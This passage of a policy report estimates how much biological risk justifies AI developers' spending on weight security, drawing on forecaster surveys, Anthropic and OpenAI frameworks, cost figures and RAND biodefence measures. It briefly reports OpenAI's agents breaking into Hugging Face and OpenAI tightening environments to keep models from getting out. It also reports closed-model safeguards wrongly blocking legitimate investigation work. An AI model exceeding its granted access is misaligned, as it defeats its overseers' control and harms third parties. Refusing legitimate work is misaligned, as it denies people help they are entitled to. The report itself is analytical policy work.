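The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters how the results of a repeat of the Cambridge laboratory trial would change their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks and 5% of those without it did, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the trial thus slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

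These answers lie close to a straight line, and each extra percentage point of novices who succeed adds about 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. At that rate, about 0.2 of the original 0.3 points would remain even if no novice succeeded. That makes sense, because accidents and attacks by professionals don't depend on what novices can do.

The line also gives a rough estimate of marginal uplift. If 5.2% of novices succeed with an open-weight model and the stolen one makes success 1.1 times as likely, the annual risk rises by about 0.01 percentage points. At a million deaths per outbreak, that is about 100 more deaths a year, of which weight security averts about 0.3. With the full fivefold effect, the risk rises by 0.4 points, which is 4,000 more deaths a year, of which security averts 13.

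*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an earlier survey that comes closer to the situation before a theft. Its 46 experts considered a world where AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus, and their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep frontier models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. Publishing stolen weights would undo part of that 0.85-percentage-point reduction until open-weight models caught up. The screening would remain in place, so 0.85 points is an upper limit on the annual risk the theft would add.

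Every estimate in the table is converted using the same three assumptions: the stolen model supplies the whole ability, the thief publishes the model, and its advantage lasts four months. For the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, a further assumption is that each outbreak kills a million people.

| Estimate | Extra deaths a year | One published theft | Averted, with a = q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
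| Greenblatt | 100,000 | 33,000 | 333 |
| Righetti | 12,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, fivefold uplift | 4,000 | 1,300 | 13 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, loss of closed models and screening | 8,500 | 2,800 | 28 |

These figures are not fully independent. Righetti drew on the earlier survey for several of his inputs, and his reviewers saw his reasoning before giving their own numbers. The results in the last column also depend on the invented 1% for a × q, and would all be ten times higher if it were 10%.

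Forecasts that depend on a future test result may also be unreliable. In the earlier survey, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of them expected this after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. When the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial, their median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's result. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the forecasts did not visibly rise after AI reached the score that experts had said would multiply the risk by five.

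## Deciding how far biological risk justifies weight-security spending

OpenAI and Anthropic attach security requirements to their capability thresholds rather than estimating how many deaths the security would avert. In 2025, both companies tightened security because of biological risk.

### The security duties in developers' frameworks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before a model required them and expected to need practice getting them right. It had also found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic kept the option of returning to weaker protections if later tests showed that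 Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3.

Weight theft matters for biological risk partly because the work is slow. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would help mainly with long processes that need repeated exchanges, and a thief with a private copy can have as many exchanges as he likes.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and employees who have no access to the weights. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic left out these attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is close to a judgement about marginal uplift.

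The standard also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened this exclusion in the month it released Opus 4. The gap matters for biological risk because such an employee might publish the weights. One of the new controls reduces this danger by requiring a second person to approve any access to the weights and by making that access expire automatically.

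Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons (CB-1), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons (CB-2), it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. It includes security at roughly SL4, which aims to stop a state's ordinary operations, only in its recommendations. Its plans include research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but under the threshold for automating AI research. The plans would therefore not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4 if one of its models crossed CB-2.

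OpenAI says it deployed additional security controls in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. Its framework requires security practices for any model at High, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these practices must stop, so they are hard to place on RAND's scale. The level above High, called Critical, is for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI commits to halting development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

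### Whether open models lower the requirements

Under both frameworks, a developer could argue for doing less once an open-weight model reaches the threshold, but no duty lapses automatically. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

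It is unclear whether this clause covers weight security, because OpenAI sometimes counts security controls as safeguards and sometimes lists them separately. If it does, any security would be more protective than that of a developer that publishes its weights, since publishing them does nothing to prevent copying. The decision would then depend on whether weaker security increases overall risk, which is the question of marginal uplift.

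Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft would not make attackers "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A developer could try to do this by pointing to an equally capable open model. But under the April 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on such a comparison. GovAI found that some developers' frameworks let them weaken precautions to match a competitor, which suggests that OpenAI's clause isn't unusual.

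### What is known about the cost

No public dollar figure appears to exist for reaching any of RAND's security levels, so the table lists what developers and RAND have disclosed.

| Aim | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop criminals (roughly SL3) | For ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 controls and had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles | The cost, and how much of it protects weights |
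| Stop a state's ordinary operations (SL4) | Anthropic recommends it for CB-2 | The cost, the time needed and the effect on research |
| Stop a leading state's top-priority operations (SL5) | Anthropic is running research projects on it | Whether any company can achieve it |

At that staffing rate, a company with 2,000 employees would have 104 people in security, and if each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $52 million. This estimate is rough because the headcount and the cost per person are both invented, and it leaves out equipment and contractors. It also includes staff the company would need anyway to protect customer data and office networks.

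Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024 and activated the measures seven months later, in May 2025. It said many of them were already in place, so a developer starting from nothing would take longer. Some were still unfinished at activation. Anthropic called its limits on how fast data could leave its systems preliminary, and hoped to lower them until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult. SL4 would presumably take longer, and Bengio and colleagues expect some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. Blockchain News reports RAND's view that SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies.

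Tighter security may cost an AI company more in lost research time than in security staff. Anthropic says its stricter reviews of code changes did not significantly slow its engineers. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements. A second halt, in September,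 lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI was mainly trying to keep its own models from getting out, so these figures don't measure the cost of preventing theft. Some of the work, such as restricting networks and removing standing privileges, serves both purposes. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research, a complete stop of two weeks costs it about $380 million, more than seven times the security payroll in the example above. The slowdown in research is therefore the first thing to estimate when working out the cost of SL4.

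Biological risk is also a stronger reason to stop criminals from stealing weights than to stop states, because states would probably keep their copies to themselves. The main biological arguments for SL4 are that a state's copy could leak later, or that the state itself might have a modest weapons programme and need the help.

### Where people disagree

No prominent organisation appears to argue outright that developers should spend less on weight security because open models exist, but that conclusion follows from how NTIA and Tse et al. reason about releases. They hold that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces what people can already download. In the last section's first worked case, security could remove the 0.3 percentage points that the stolen model added, but not the 3% chance that the group already had. The argument is good when applied to known weapons or to novices, where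 the gap between open and closed models seems small. It is weaker for trained teams, because nobody has measured how much they gain from the closed model.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead act on the view that security matters most shortly before a model crosses a new threshold. Good defences take months or years to build, so a developer that waits for proof will have them too late. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. But a company that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger may never find a reason to stop. Anthropic said it might relax ASL-3 for Opus 4, but a year later it had made ASL-3 the minimum for every model at CB-1. Open-weight models have probably overtaken Opus 4, so there is less biological reason to guard that model, though the minimum could still be right for other reasons.

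Others doubt that guarding closed weights achieves much while other companies release comparable models. Anthropic makes a related argument about safety in general in its current policy, which says that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore wants rules for the whole industry. Applied to theft, the argument is that security reduces risk only until an open-weight model catches up. Security would help for longer if governments could postpone such releases, and in the earlier calculation tripling the lag multiplied the benefit by nine. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, but several of the best ones come from Chinese companies that American rules would not bind.

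Supporters of open release point to its benefits for defence and research. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Their letter, quoted by CBS News, said that open models "broaden defensive capability" and allow people to find and fix vulnerabilities. That month, Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Ryan Greenblatt argues that open models also help researchers study how to keep AI under control.

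Dario Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim about safety, writing that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. The evidence for defensive benefits comes mostly from cybersecurity, where a defender can fix a flaw within days of finding it. Vaccines and treatments take much longer, so open models may help defenders less in biology.

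A developer can accept these benefits and still protect its own unreleased models. Google signed the letter and keeps its most capable models closed. The case for open release is therefore mainly an argument against banning open weights and has little bearing on how much to spend on preventing theft.

### The next dollar

Unlike weight security, a theft-robust defence, such as screening DNA orders, also works against groups that use an open-weight model or no AI. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that groups with open-weight models make 0.5 attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success, and that each success kills a million people. That is 15,000 expected deaths a year, or 5,000 over the four months in which a stolen copy has an advantage. The security programme in that example averted five of the deaths that a theft would add. A theft-robust defence would save as many lives over those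 four months if it reduced the existing risk by 0.1%. If the stolen model had a decisive ability that open models lacked, the programme would avert 83 deaths, and the defence would have to reduce the existing risk by 1.7% to match it.

Some of these defences would save lives even if nobody attempted an attack. Epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of 2.36 million people a year. If better outbreak response cut that toll by 0.1%, it would save about 2,400 people a year.

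RAND published a strategy in August 2026 that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The table groups them as RAND does. The last column is this report's inference, not RAND's, about which measures would still work after a theft.

| Purpose | Measures | Effect on a group with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models | 3 | Weak for the stolen model itself, but the group still can't use data or tools it doesn't have |
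| Screen products and the customers who buy them | 1 | Unchanged |
| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Unchanged |
| Detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs | 2 | Nothing to monitor on the group's own machines, though agencies can still share other signs |

Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says in RAND's October podcast (2026) that attackers could get around any single layer of defence, so the measures have to support one another. The strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which would kill far more than the million people assumed in the example. RAND also recommends different defences for different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a funded group or a state may be easier to deter by raising the cost of an attack or the chance of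 getting caught.

Funded teams are also the non-state groups most likely to benefit from stolen weights, so attribution and early warning may matter more against them than restricting information does. But the threat of punishment won't deter people who expect to die or who want publicity, so defense against those people has to rely more on physical barriers and outbreak response.

These defences also have limits. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to expand the lists could fall behind because data collection is slow and uneven. Limits on public biological data could also slow research, according to an Axios article in which Guerra proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can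 still use the most sensitive datasets. RAND cautions that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

Some defences don't need new technology. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends, among other measures, enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment. CSIS describes good biodefence policy as "high-return, low-cost", though nobody appears to have published a comparison with weight security in lives saved per dollar. The arithmetic above suggests that a government free to choose should usually spend its next dollar for reducing biological risk on defences that still work if weights are stolen.

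A developer, by contrast, controls its own servers, while screening depends on suppliers and governments. Its money may therefore reduce risk more when spent on its own security, until someone has built a screening system worth funding. It must also protect the models it trains during the years others spend building these defences. As the defences improve, someone who buys stolen weights can do less with them, so guarding the weights does less to reduce biological risk. Restraint on open releases makes guarding them more valuable, because a stolen copy then keeps its advantage over open models for longer.

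### Reasons to guard weights that have nothing to do with biology

By August 2026, cyber risk had become a more urgent reason than biological risk to spend on weight security. OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of the weights among the company's responses. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

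A thief might gain more in cyber than in biology, because CAISI found open models much further behind at building software exploits than at answering science questions. But open models are catching up in cyber too. Axios reports that in Z.ai's tests, the company's newer GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities and trailed only those two at developing exploits. An analyst who discounts the biological risk because of open models should apply the same discount to the cyber risk.

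Rivalry between states is another reason to protect weights, and a better reason than biological risk to pay for SL4. A government that steals a frontier model can use it in its own military or AI research without passing it to anyone. Anthropic's most ambitious security goals are for models that could automate AI research, because it fears that faster progress could upset the balance of power between states. Open-weight models reduce this danger less if the stolen copy helps the thief build its next model sooner, since that benefit could last after open-weight models catch up with the copy.

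A developer also loses money when someone steals its product, so it has a strong reason to prevent theft even without outside pressure. Legal requirements give it another reason. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its safety and security practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

The same controls serve all these purposes, so a small biological benefit may not affect whether they are worth funding. Suppose a security programme costs $300 million and its benefits for cyber security, state rivalry and the company's revenue are worth $400 million. The company should pay for it whether the biological benefit is zero or $50 million. If the other benefits were worth only $100 million, a biological benefit of $50 million would still be too little to justify the programme, but one of $830 million would be enough on its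 own.

### A procedure for setting the biological share

The biological share is the part of a security budget that a developer or government can justify by the biological harm it averts. Suppose that averting one expected death is worth $10 million, a little below the values that U.S. agencies have recently used. Averting the five expected deaths in the first worked case is then worth $50 million, and averting the 83 in the case with a decisive ability is worth about $830 million. The decision then takes five steps.

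1. Choose the models to protect. These are the ones that will exist when the security work is finished, which for some measures is years away.
2. Compare a helpful-only version of the closed model with the best open-weight model, giving both the same tools and any extra training an attacker could afford. Use long biological tasks, and include trained people as well as novices.
3. Estimate the deaths that the extra security would avert, as a range that includes zero if the tests allow it. Convert the result to money.
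4. Add the benefits for cyber, state rivalry and the company itself, and check whether biology changes the decision.
5. Compare the biological part with what the same money could achieve through screening, early warning or outbreak response, if there is a programme ready to use it.

The comparison in the second step should be repeated whenever a leading closed or open-weight model comes out. The next table shows how particular findings should change the biological share.

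| Finding | Biological share |
|---|---|
| A closed model reaches CB-2 and no open-weight model has | Raise sharply |
| A trial shows trained people succeeding clearly more often with the closed model than with an open one | Raise |
| The lag in biology grows, for example because open developers filter their training data | Raise, after checking how much the filtering reduced the underlying risk |
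| The newest closed model saves experts time but doesn't produce feasible plans for novel weapons | Hold, and prepare for the next threshold |
| Closed models score higher, but only on short written questions | Hold |
| An open-weight model matches the closed one on long biological tasks | Lower for that model, but not automatically for its successor |
| Effective screening becomes compulsory in the main supplier countries | Lower, if tests show that it catches new designs |

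Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 fit the fourth row. How much a developer should prepare depends on how likely its next model is to cross the threshold. Suppose a programme costs $200 million, and its biological benefit is $50 million if the model doesn't cross and $830 million if it does. The expected biological benefit alone covers the cost once the chance of crossing reaches about 19%, so the spending is justified well before the developer is sure.

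A developer's announcement that a model has reached High or CB-1 should only prompt the comparison in step two. The easiest mistake is to treat it as a measure of what a thief would gain. The opposite mistake is to cut security controls because today's open and closed models are close in capability, when those controls would have protected a model two years from now.

It is also a mistake to judge additional spending by the value of the whole programme. The first controls may stop most criminals cheaply, while the last ones slow research and stop only spies who would not have shared the weights. To reduce biological risk, the money may be better spent on tighter control over the employees ASL-3 doesn't cover.

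Governments can also count the same reduction in risk twice when they set budgets. If a government assumes that DNA screening will halve the chance of a successful attack, it should also halve its estimate of how much weight security reduces biological risk. The lower estimate applies only once the screening works, so a planned system doesn't justify weaker weight security in the meantime.
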